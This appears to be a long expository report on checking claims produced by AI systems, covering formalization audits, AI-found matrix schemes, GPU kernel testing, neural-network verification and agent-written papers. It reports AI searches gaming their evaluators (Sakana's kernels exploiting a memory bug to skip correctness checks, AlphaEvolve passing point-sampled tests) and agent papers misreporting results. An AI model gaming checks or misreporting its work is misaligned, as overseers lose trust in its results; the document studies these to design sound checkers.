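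AI systems that check each other's translations may share a misunderstanding. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified definitions and theorems. Other AI systems did most of the checking of whether the translations preserved the books' meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user could not find any that had been formalized accurately.

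### Changing one condition

Another test is to change one condition or number in the formal statement and run the check again. The theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 requires x to be at least −1 and is false without that condition, since the polynomial equals −9 at x = −2. If a proof still passed after someone removed the condition, the formal statement could not be the intended one.

A pass does not always indicate a problem, because true theorems sometimes include conditions they do not need. The test can also miss a real mismatch. If someone changed m + 5 to m + 4 in OpenAI's Lean theorem, its present proof would no longer work, so the proof depends on that condition. But the test would not reveal that the paper states a different condition, which an auditor can find only by comparing the paper with the Lean theorem.

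At the end of the audit, each claim receives one of five verdicts. If several apply, the claim gets the one that comes first in this list:

- *Statement changed*: the formal version establishes something else.
- *Undecided*: nobody can yet tell whether the two versions agree, for example because the claim is ambiguous.
- *Not proven*: a faithful attempt failed.
- *Proof changed*: the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's.
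- *Faithful*: the audit found no difference.

Lean's acceptance alone would not distinguish between the first, fourth and fifth of these. But Eigner and colleagues have not measured how often their audit finds mismatches, and their worked example stopped before the audit. In their implementation, the same AI writes the formal versions for every tool, reads them back and carries out the audit, so it could repeat the same mistake at every stage.

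### Human review of the definitions

The remaining safeguard is a person who understands both the subject and the formal language. Bloom reviewed every AI-written statement in his benchmark. When a problem had several possible meanings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. For another Erdős problem, number 367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

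Reviewing a statement is usually much easier than reviewing its proof. Bastounis and colleagues warn that formal proofs are becoming too long for people to catch mistranslations, and mention a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who only wants to know that the theorem is true can skip almost all of those lines, because its statement needs little more than whole numbers and powers. The statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem takes more care to review, since it depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution, and an error in any of them could change its meaning. A textbook is even harder to review, because every theorem in it is a separate claim.

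Even a correct review leaves open whether the theorem answers the question people cared about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as the official problem permits. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese news report that draws on *Scientific American*, reports that mathematicians disagree about the result's significance because it doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly.

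## Constructions, algorithms and faster code found by AI search

A claim is much easier to state faithfully when it is only that an object with some simple property exists, because the producer can supply the object itself as the certificate. Cole's two factors were a certificate of this kind, and so are many of the constructions and algorithms that AI systems have found by search, including new ways of multiplying matrices.

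### Strassen's seven products

Take two 2×2 matrices, one with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the other with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has four entries:

    top left    = ae + bg        top right    = af + bh
    bottom left = ce + dg        bottom right = cf + dh

The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that needs seven:

    p₁ = a(f − h)                p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
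    p₂ = (a + b)h                p₆ = d(g − e)
    p₃ = (c + d)e                p₇ = (c − a)(e + f)
    p₄ = (b − d)(g + h)

    top left    = p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂        top right    = p₁ + p₂
    bottom left = p₃ + p₆                  bottom right = p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃

The letters can also stand for matrices. A program can split two large matrices into quarters, keep splitting the quarters the same way, and save one multiplication in eight at every level. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n³.

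A program checks the scheme by comparing tables of numbers. The target table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for every combination of an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second and an entry of the product. A cell contains 1 if the product of the two input entries belongs in that output entry, and 0 if not. Each of p₁ to p₇ has a table of the same shape, where each cell is the product of the two input entries' coefficients in that p and the coefficient of that p in the output entry. The scheme is correct if the seven tables add up to the target.

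For example, the product ah does not belong in the top right entry, so that cell should be 0. p₁ contributes 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 and p₂ contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the sum is 0. After 64 such comparisons, the reader knows that the scheme works for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

Mathematicians call a three-way table a *tensor*, and a sum of this kind a *tensor decomposition*. *Symmetries of matrix multiplication algorithms. I* (2015) points out that adding up Strassen's seven tensors also guards against mistakes in copying the formulas.

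For 4×4 matrices the table has 16³ = 4,096 cells. If the scheme uses 48 products, the check takes about 400,000 small multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Finding a scheme is much harder. Even for 3×3 matrices and 23 products, it means solving 729 cubic equations in 621 unknowns, according to *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019). Julian Laderman said that he did this by hand in 1976. *A New General-Purpose Method to Multiply 3x3 Matrices Using Only 23 Multiplications* (2011) describes solving the equations modulo 2, then modulo 4, and finding that the solutions always seemed to hold for ordinary numbers too. Each solution can be checked with the same 729 comparisons.

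### Search coupled to an evaluator

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) learned by trial and error to find tensor decompositions, and accepted only valid ones. Its best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 products, two fewer than Strassen's scheme applied twice. The 47-product scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

FunSearch, which followed in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite a short Python function. An *evaluator*, a program that runs each version and scores its output, selects which versions to keep. One result was a large *cap set*, a set of points in which each point is a list of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For lists of length eight, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points have only one possible third point that would complete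 a forbidden triple, so a checker goes through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point is not in the set.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that rewrites whole programs of up to hundreds of lines. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several. They usually had it write programs to search for the object they wanted, instead of writing the object itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object so far, and received the score of the object it found. These programs are often hard to understand, but checking the result requires only the object.

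This also lets readers compare systems whose methods are secret. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Readers can verify such a comparison if both teams publish the objects their systems found.

### The record for 4×4 matrices

| Year | Scheme | Products | Entries it works for |
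|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | Any |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2024 | Igor Kaporin | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Any that can be halved |

AlphaEvolve's scheme was one of 14 matrix-multiplication results that the *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports as improvements. It used complex numbers, which would make it awkward for most applications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Their method uses the identity AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B), which holds for any invertible matrix V because V and its inverse cancel. Inserting such matrices changes a scheme's coefficients but not its number of products, and they found a choice that turns every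 coefficient into an ordinary fraction. Their paper includes the full program and a command that verifies it in the algebra software Maple. They report that independent work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan in February 2026 confirmed the result. That work also found that Kaporin's scheme is different and cannot be rewritten this way without complex numbers.

Besides products, a scheme needs additions and multiplications by constants. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 of these other operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced this to 204 in October 2026. For large n × n matrices, the total is then about 7.4·n^2.7925 operations, against 6·n^2.8074 for a standard improvement of Strassen's scheme. By these formulas, the new scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than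 about a million rows. Other variants first re-encode the matrices, and their threshold would fall to a few thousand rows if the operations for re-encoding were ignored. The certificate proves that the scheme works with 48 products but doesn't show that it is faster, and Dumas and colleagues claim no measured speedup.

### Better than the record, but perhaps not new or best

A scheme with 48 products proves that 48 are enough, but not that 47 are too few. Proving that would require ruling out every scheme with 47 products, much as a solver's proof of optimality rules out every better solution.

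Another of the 67 problems has the same one-sided character. It asks for the largest constant C such that every non-negative function f satisfies

max ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ≥ C · (∫ f(x) dx)²,

where the maximum is over t from −1/2 to 1/2 and the integral on the right runs from −1/4 to 1/4. Any single function gives an upper limit on C. If f is 1 between −1/4 and 1/4 and 0 elsewhere, the left side is 1/2 and the squared integral is 1/4, so C is at most 2. Mathematicians had already found a function that lowers the limit to 1.50992. AlphaEvolve beat that, in the cheapest runs for a few dollars' worth of language-model use. But the best lower limit was 1.28, and no example can raise it, because it has to hold for every f.

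An example may also not be enough to prove a claim that covers infinitely many sizes. A *Kakeya set* in a p × p × p grid of points that wraps around at its edges contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a way to construct small Kakeya sets for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. These sets have at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. A program can confirm this for p = 5 or p = 13, but not for every such prime. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a proof and a third, AlphaProof, to formalize it in Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

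The four-dimensional recipe also turned out to be close to a published one, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper. A checker cannot detect such overlap, because novelty depends on what other people have written. Kaporin had published a 48-product scheme about six months before Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve's as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm of 1969, which it called the previous best "in this setting".

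In the most literal sense, 48 multiplications had been enough since 1968, when Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true for complex numbers but generally false when the entries are themselves matrices. Winograd's method therefore cannot be applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix, while AlphaEvolve's scheme can. An accurate claim about either method has to state whether it requires this assumption. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that only 38% of 24 systems reported any method of checking novelty.

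### Testing whether faster code computes the same thing

AI systems also search for faster *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). The producer usually claims that the new kernel computes the same function as the original and runs faster.

Testing the first claim with ordinary decimals requires tolerating small differences, because computers round and adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A wrong kernel may therefore pass the test. Working with whole numbers modulo a prime p avoids this problem, because every operation, including division by anything except 0, gives an exact result.

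If both programs compute polynomials modulo p, so does their difference. Suppose this difference is non-zero and has degree at most d. If the tester picks each input independently and uniformly from the p possible values, then by the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* the probability that the difference evaluates to 0, and the test misses it, is at most d/p.

Suppose the original program computes (x + y)² and the new one computes x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2. Modulo 101, it is 0 only if x or y is 0, which happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or 1.97%, just under the bound of 2/101, or 1.98%. Three independent tests all miss the error less than once in 100,000 tries. Freivalds' test for matrix products uses the same idea.

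The bound is useless if the degree is at least p. For example, the polynomial x¹⁰¹ − x is 0 for every x modulo 101. The test also fails if p divides every coefficient of the difference, because then no choice of inputs will reveal the error.

Neural networks use exponentials as well as polynomials, and *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to exponentials. The system searches for faster versions of a program built from operations such as matrix multiplication, division and exponentials, with at most one exponential on any path from input to output. It calculates with two primes, p and q, where q divides p − 1. It takes numbers inside an exponent modulo q and all others modulo p. It replaces eˣ with ωˣ, where ω is a random number with ω^q = 1 modulo p, so adding exponents still multiplies the results.

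Equivalent programs always pass. If the difference between two programs has k exponential terms, one test may miss it with probability close to 1 − 1/k, so reducing the risk of a miss to δ requires on the order of k·ln(1/δ) tests. The theorem also requires q to be larger than d·k⁴.

The implementation Wu and colleagues describe does not always meet these conditions. It uses p = 227 and q = 113 for speed, and runs a single test. Even with d = 1, the condition on q fails once k reaches 4. They acknowledge that incorrect programs could pass, though they had not observed any, and they planned a stricter test for the final winner.

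A stricter test would still leave gaps. The test runs a version of each operation written for remainders, while the delivered kernel uses separate code for decimals. Rounding can also make mathematically equal programs give different results. In the half-precision arithmetic of Mirage's benchmarks, (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2,049. The method also cannot handle ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, because remainders are neither positive nor negative. For such programs, Wu and colleagues built a verifier that relies on mathematical properties that the user supplies.

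No comparable test exists for speed, which depends on the machine. One kernel that Mirage found was 1.9 times as fast as existing ones on Nvidia's A100 chip and 1.6 times as fast on the H100. Wu and colleagues averaged each measurement over 1,000 runs. Claims about faster training code can be even harder to check. If a change lowers the precision or reorders updates, the new program is no longer equivalent to the old one, and the producer has to measure the trained model's quality as well as the training time.

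### When the search exploits the evaluator

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write GPU kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. Users who ran the kernels soon found one that was about three times slower than the code it replaced. Within days, Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code's memory handling that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

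In one kind of memory exploit, the test program computes the right answer and then frees the memory that holds it. The kernel allocates memory for its own output, receives the same block and writes nothing. The block still holds the right answer, so the kernel passes the test, and it runs very fast because it computes nothing.

Georgiev and colleagues saw similar behaviour in mathematics and called it a "cheating phenomenon". AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points, and others that relied on the judgement of cheap language models. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.42)(x − 0.48) passes every test, but at 0.45 it equals −0.0009. A person would be unlikely to choose this function by accident, but a search will tend to find one like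 it if dipping below zero improves the score.

Exact arithmetic closes this loophole if the checker tests the condition itself and not a sample of points. A program that uses fractions instead of rounded decimals can calculate this function's lowest value exactly and show that it is negative. A matrix scheme that a numerical search finds in decimals also needs an exact check. A total of 0.9999999 in a cell that should contain 1 does not prove the scheme correct, because for some tensors, sums of too few products can come arbitrarily close without ever being exact.

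The evaluator that guides the search need not be exact, provided that a separate, exact checker examines the final object. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting the pairs that touched.

Hidden inputs protect against code that stores the answers to known tests. The tester draws the inputs at random after receiving the code and varies both their size and their values. The Schwartz–Zippel bound and the bound for Freivalds' test also depend on this secrecy.

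For kernels, the tester should also keep the reference answer and the clock in a separate process that the kernel cannot reach, and fill the output memory with junk before each run. The clock must run until the GPU has finished, since a GPU returns control to the main program before the work is done. The tester should also check the outputs of the timed runs, because a kernel could otherwise do the work during the correctness test and skip it when timed.

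Writing a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints needed to guide it to valid solutions. Engineers now also use AlphaEvolve on production-style code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to programs that run on Google's own chips and compute on encrypted data. There too, the search builds on whatever programs the evaluator accepts as correct.

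## Proofs about the behaviour of a trained model

A trained neural network is also the product of a search, but unlike a cap set or a multiplication scheme, it proves very little by itself. It is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose multipliers, called *weights*, come from training on examples. Anyone with the weights can run the network on a chosen input and see the output. But the claims people care about, such as "no slight change to this photograph makes the network misread the road sign", usually cover inputs that nobody has tried.

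*Neural-network verification* deals with claims that a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. An input from the set whose output lacks the property is a *counterexample*. One counterexample refutes the claim, and a checker can confirm it by running the network once. Showing that the claim is true requires a proof because it must hold for every input in the set.

### Proving that an output is never negative

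Take a network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = relu(a + b) − relu(a − b),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. The claim is that y is never negative.

The quickest method, *interval arithmetic*, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since a + b lies between 0 and 2, so does relu(a + b). Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, relu(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1, so y ≥ −1, which is true but too weak. For y to reach −1, a + b would have to be 0 while a − b was 1, which would require b = −½, outside its allowed range. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds the two terms separately.

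A verifier can do better by splitting on the sign of a − b:

- If a − b ≤ 0, the second relu gives 0, so y = a + b. Adding a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.
- If a − b ≥ 0, neither relu changes its input, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. Doubling b ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.

The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, which are 1 and 1 in one case and 0 and 2 in the other. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the weighted inequalities add up to the bound. This again uses linear-programming duality, applied to each case separately.

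The other relu needs no split, because a + b is never negative. In a large network, many relus can receive inputs of either sign, and each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers try to use few splits. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

### Verifiers that write proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou. They knew of no earlier verifier that could justify the answer "no counterexample exists". Marabou's certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split on one relu, and each leaf contains a contradiction, often as a list of multipliers that combine the constraints. In one example, the multipliers show that a variable required to be at least 0 can be at most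 −2.

The approach was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reported certificates for 113 of 180 problems from this set. The approach needs a lot of computation for larger networks, because the size of the tree depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

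### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of verifiers. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million in VGG16, which classifies photographs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reported that all 18 properties specified for VGG16 hold. Each property concerns small changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, so the results don't apply to other photographs.

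Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two transformers in the competition's image-recognition benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. The properties to be proved allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN reported a proof for 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each.

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and verification showed that it stayed correct on 66.0% when pixels could change by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% verified.

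In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. For 1,182 of them it gave counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the networks. For the other 1,982 it reported that no counterexample exists, but the competition does not require a proof. SAT competitions require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them for neural networks a longer-term goal.

The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but they can only penalize errors that are detected. A tool called SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs it finds, and may then report that no counterexample exists. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks because its guesses matched the other tools' answers.

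On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold and got full marks, far ahead of the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may be right about all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. With a certificate for each property, others could check ACT's results.

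Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, and call it "vibe-coded". If such tools wrote proofs, a user could rely on their answers without reading or trusting the AI-written code.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the example with a and b, we can also prove that y is greater than 0 whenever b is, if arithmetic is exact. With a = 1 and b = 0.000000001, y should be 0.000000002. But in the usual 32-bit format, a + b and a − b both round to 1, so the program returns y = 0 and the theorem doesn't hold for it.

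Rounding can also affect the verifier. Isac and colleagues warn that a verifier repeatedly transforms many equations, and that the accumulated errors could make it unsound. A certificate helps only if its checker avoids this problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's proof checker also uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language whose theorem prover can prove facts about the checker.

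Even counterexamples can be ambiguous. Earlier competitions allowed them to miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance. If a property held for every input up to 1 but failed at 1.00001, one tool could prove it, another could submit 1.00001 as a counterexample, and the rules could count both answers as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the limits exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the output. If that output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not use the counterexample to penalize a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a particular program rounds.

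### Adding noise to the input

*Randomised smoothing* works for networks that are too large to analyse step by step. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version that runs the original network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

If the most common answer has probability p greater than ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance σ·z of the original, where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, z is about 1.28 and the distance is about 0.64.

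When the image moves, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and after a short move the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the common answer from the rest, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The probability of the common answer then falls to ½ only when the cloud's centre reaches the boundary, after moving exactly σ·z.

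The user has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of about 1.23 for the same σ. As with Freivalds' test, the checker should draw its own random numbers.

The network's size affects only how much compute it takes to run. But the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers only the smoothed classifier, so a user who runs the original network to save time loses it. In the 2026 competition, the tools NNV and n2v handled larger networks with a different statistical method, *conformal prediction*, which also gave only probabilistic guarantees.

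### Proving accuracy from an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Guarantees about small changes to one image do not provide such bounds. The proofs rely on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network's weights carry out.

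The models receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model is a tiny transformer with a single *attention* step, which determines how much each number influences the output. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can test them all. Four numbers was the longest input for which this was practical.

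Examining the weights showed that a model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. For the input 5, 9, 58, 60, it gives 60 about 12 times as much attention as 58, so it answers 60. The network also has a direct path that bypasses attention, but this has almost no effect on the answers.

Each proof combines a program C with a mathematical argument Q. C takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q proves that, for any weights, this number is at most the model's true accuracy. A reader who accepts Q only has to run C to get a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

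The explanation guides the design of C but isn't part of the trusted base. Where the explanation doesn't determine part of the network's behaviour, C uses the worst case for the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound C returns is low but still valid.

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies. One tests every input. Another, the "cubic" strategy, considers only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives a bound for all inputs from these. The other 100 are variants of a kind that needs less computation, because it uses more of the explanation of how the model works to avoid going through even those inputs.

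| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement in bounding errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic strategy proves most of the true accuracy with about four million times less work than testing every input. Reducing the work by another factor of about 16 lowers the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lost points are accuracy that the models have but the proof doesn't establish.

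### Errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. A trained network contains many small, noise-like effects that no explanation accounts for. Since nobody knows how these effects combine, a proof has to cover the worst combination.

Suppose a network has ten steps, and each adds an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors were independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their sum would typically be about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1.0. If each step could also double the error it receives, the worst case would be 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or 102.3, and the bound would probably be useless.

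Even in the tiny models, where the direct path hardly affects the answers, the proven accuracy fell to about 0.0003% in one strategy that bounded that path crudely. A large language model has dozens of layers, each with far more unexplained detail.

Compact proofs may still be useful for judging explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider them promising for this purpose in *Evaluating Explanations*. They describe a case in which two research groups published contradictory explanations of the same model, although both had seemed valid. A tighter bound for the same amount of computation counts in an explanation's favour. The bound has to be weighed against the computation it requires, because testing every input gives a perfect bound without explaining the model.

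Later work certifies narrower claims about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings about a network's behaviour on one input also hold for all inputs within a small distance of it. It does this for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The second-layer tests covered 480 combinations of text, position and attention unit, but used only five texts. The certificates concern where parts of the model direct their attention, and do not bound what GPT-2 will write.

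### Arguments that give up proof

*Heuristic arguments* are meant to cover more than proofs can, but without the guarantee. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022. In a heuristic argument, one estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent, and revises the estimate if someone points out a connection between them.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when two of its internal units are active together, and each is active on one input in a thousand. The units might always be active together, so from this information alone a proof can only show that the probability of a dangerous answer is at most one in a thousand. A heuristic argument based on the assumption that the units are independent gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone finds that both units respond to the same word, the estimate rises. For the ten-step network without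 doubling, assuming independence gives an error of about 0.3 instead of 1.0.

An estimate of this kind may be much closer to the truth than a proven bound, but it isn't a certificate, because checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal whether the producer missed a connection or deliberately left one out. The independence assumption is also least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety, because training or an attacker may have linked the two units.

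### What a transcript can prove

"This model can produce working code for a given attack" is an existential claim, and a transcript may be enough to prove it. Finding a prompt that works may take thousands of attempts, but a reader with the weights can check it by running the model on the prompt and testing the code. Readers who don't have the weights must trust the producer's word that the transcript is genuine.

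A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually gives every possible token some probability above zero, so in that sense it can produce any text. A useful specification of what a model can write would therefore state a minimum probability. The checker can calculate the probability of a given reply by running the model over it once. If a reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of at least 0.9, the model writes that exact reply at least 12% of the time.

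The specification also has to rule out prompts that contain the answer. If the prompt includes the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, a transcript in which the model gives them certifies only that it can repeat them, not that it can factor.

### Why "never" and "cannot" are different

One transcript can refute the claim that a model never behaves a certain way, but no number of transcripts without that behaviour can prove the claim. Sampling can put an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs on a stated kind of input, but it cannot rule out that the model behaves normally except when the prompt contains one particular phrase.

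*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that only runs the model and looks at its outputs needs about as many runs as there are inputs. If it skipped an input, a second model could differ from the first only on that input, and the verifier would have to give both the same verdict. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

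A verifier that examines the weights can avoid this limit, as it does in the two-input example, where there are infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. But for large language models, the known methods require too many splits or give bounds that are too loose. Showing that a model "cannot" do something is even harder. A proof that covered every prompt for the present weights would not be enough, because someone might give the model new tools or train it further.

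Better verifiers would still need a specification. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" that a program can apply to every text. The same paragraph about a poison may help a doctor or a murderer, so the text alone does not determine whether it is harmful. "Deceptive" is harder to define, because it depends on what the model represents as true and what effect it is trying to have, and researchers have no agreed way to determine either from the weights.

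One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, illustrates the difficulty using a simpler property. A chatbot should recognize when a user asks whether it is human, however the user phrases the question. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of such questions and used a language model to convert each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. For each original question, they found the smallest box containing the lists for all its rewordings. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The benchmark also covers medical questions.

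Across both subjects, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A valid proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that converts sentences into numbers is outside the verified network, so it belongs to the trusted base.

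A producer could use a second AI model to define "harmful", and claim, for example, that the main model never writes anything the second model flags. This claim would be precise, but a proof of it would not rule out harmful text that the second model fails to flag. Training the main model to avoid being flagged would also push it towards such text.

Some universal claims about large models are easy to prove because they don't depend on the weights. If a short program discards every illegal move that a chess-playing model suggests, the whole system never plays an illegal move, however the model behaves. The proof only has to cover the short program and the rules of chess. This works because the rules define an illegal move exactly. Nobody has yet defined a deceptive answer exactly, so the same method can't yet prove that a system never gives one.

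## Tying a reported number to the run that produced it

Most AI papers report measurements, such as "the model classified 87.3% of the test images correctly", rather than trying to prove something about every possible input. To confirm such a number, a reader has to check that it matches an entry for the same quantity in the saved output, and that the program, model and data named in the paper produced that output. Readers of an agent's paper often see neither the code nor the output files.

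### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined how numbers get from an agent's files into its paper. It used the results of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's designers released the agents' papers and working files.

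A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged all 135 submissions, beginning with an integrity gate. The gate included checks of whether the method in the paper matched the code and whether the reported values matched recorded outputs. Only 21 submissions passed it. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. The judge recorded failures on 52% of the checks that compared code with paper, but on only 1% of those that looked for hard-coded results.

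The judge was an OpenAI model, and 17 of the 21 successful submissions came from OpenAI's two agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. Claude also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work. But it passed 12 of the 30, and the original judge had passed 6 of them, so the low pass rate depends partly on the judge.

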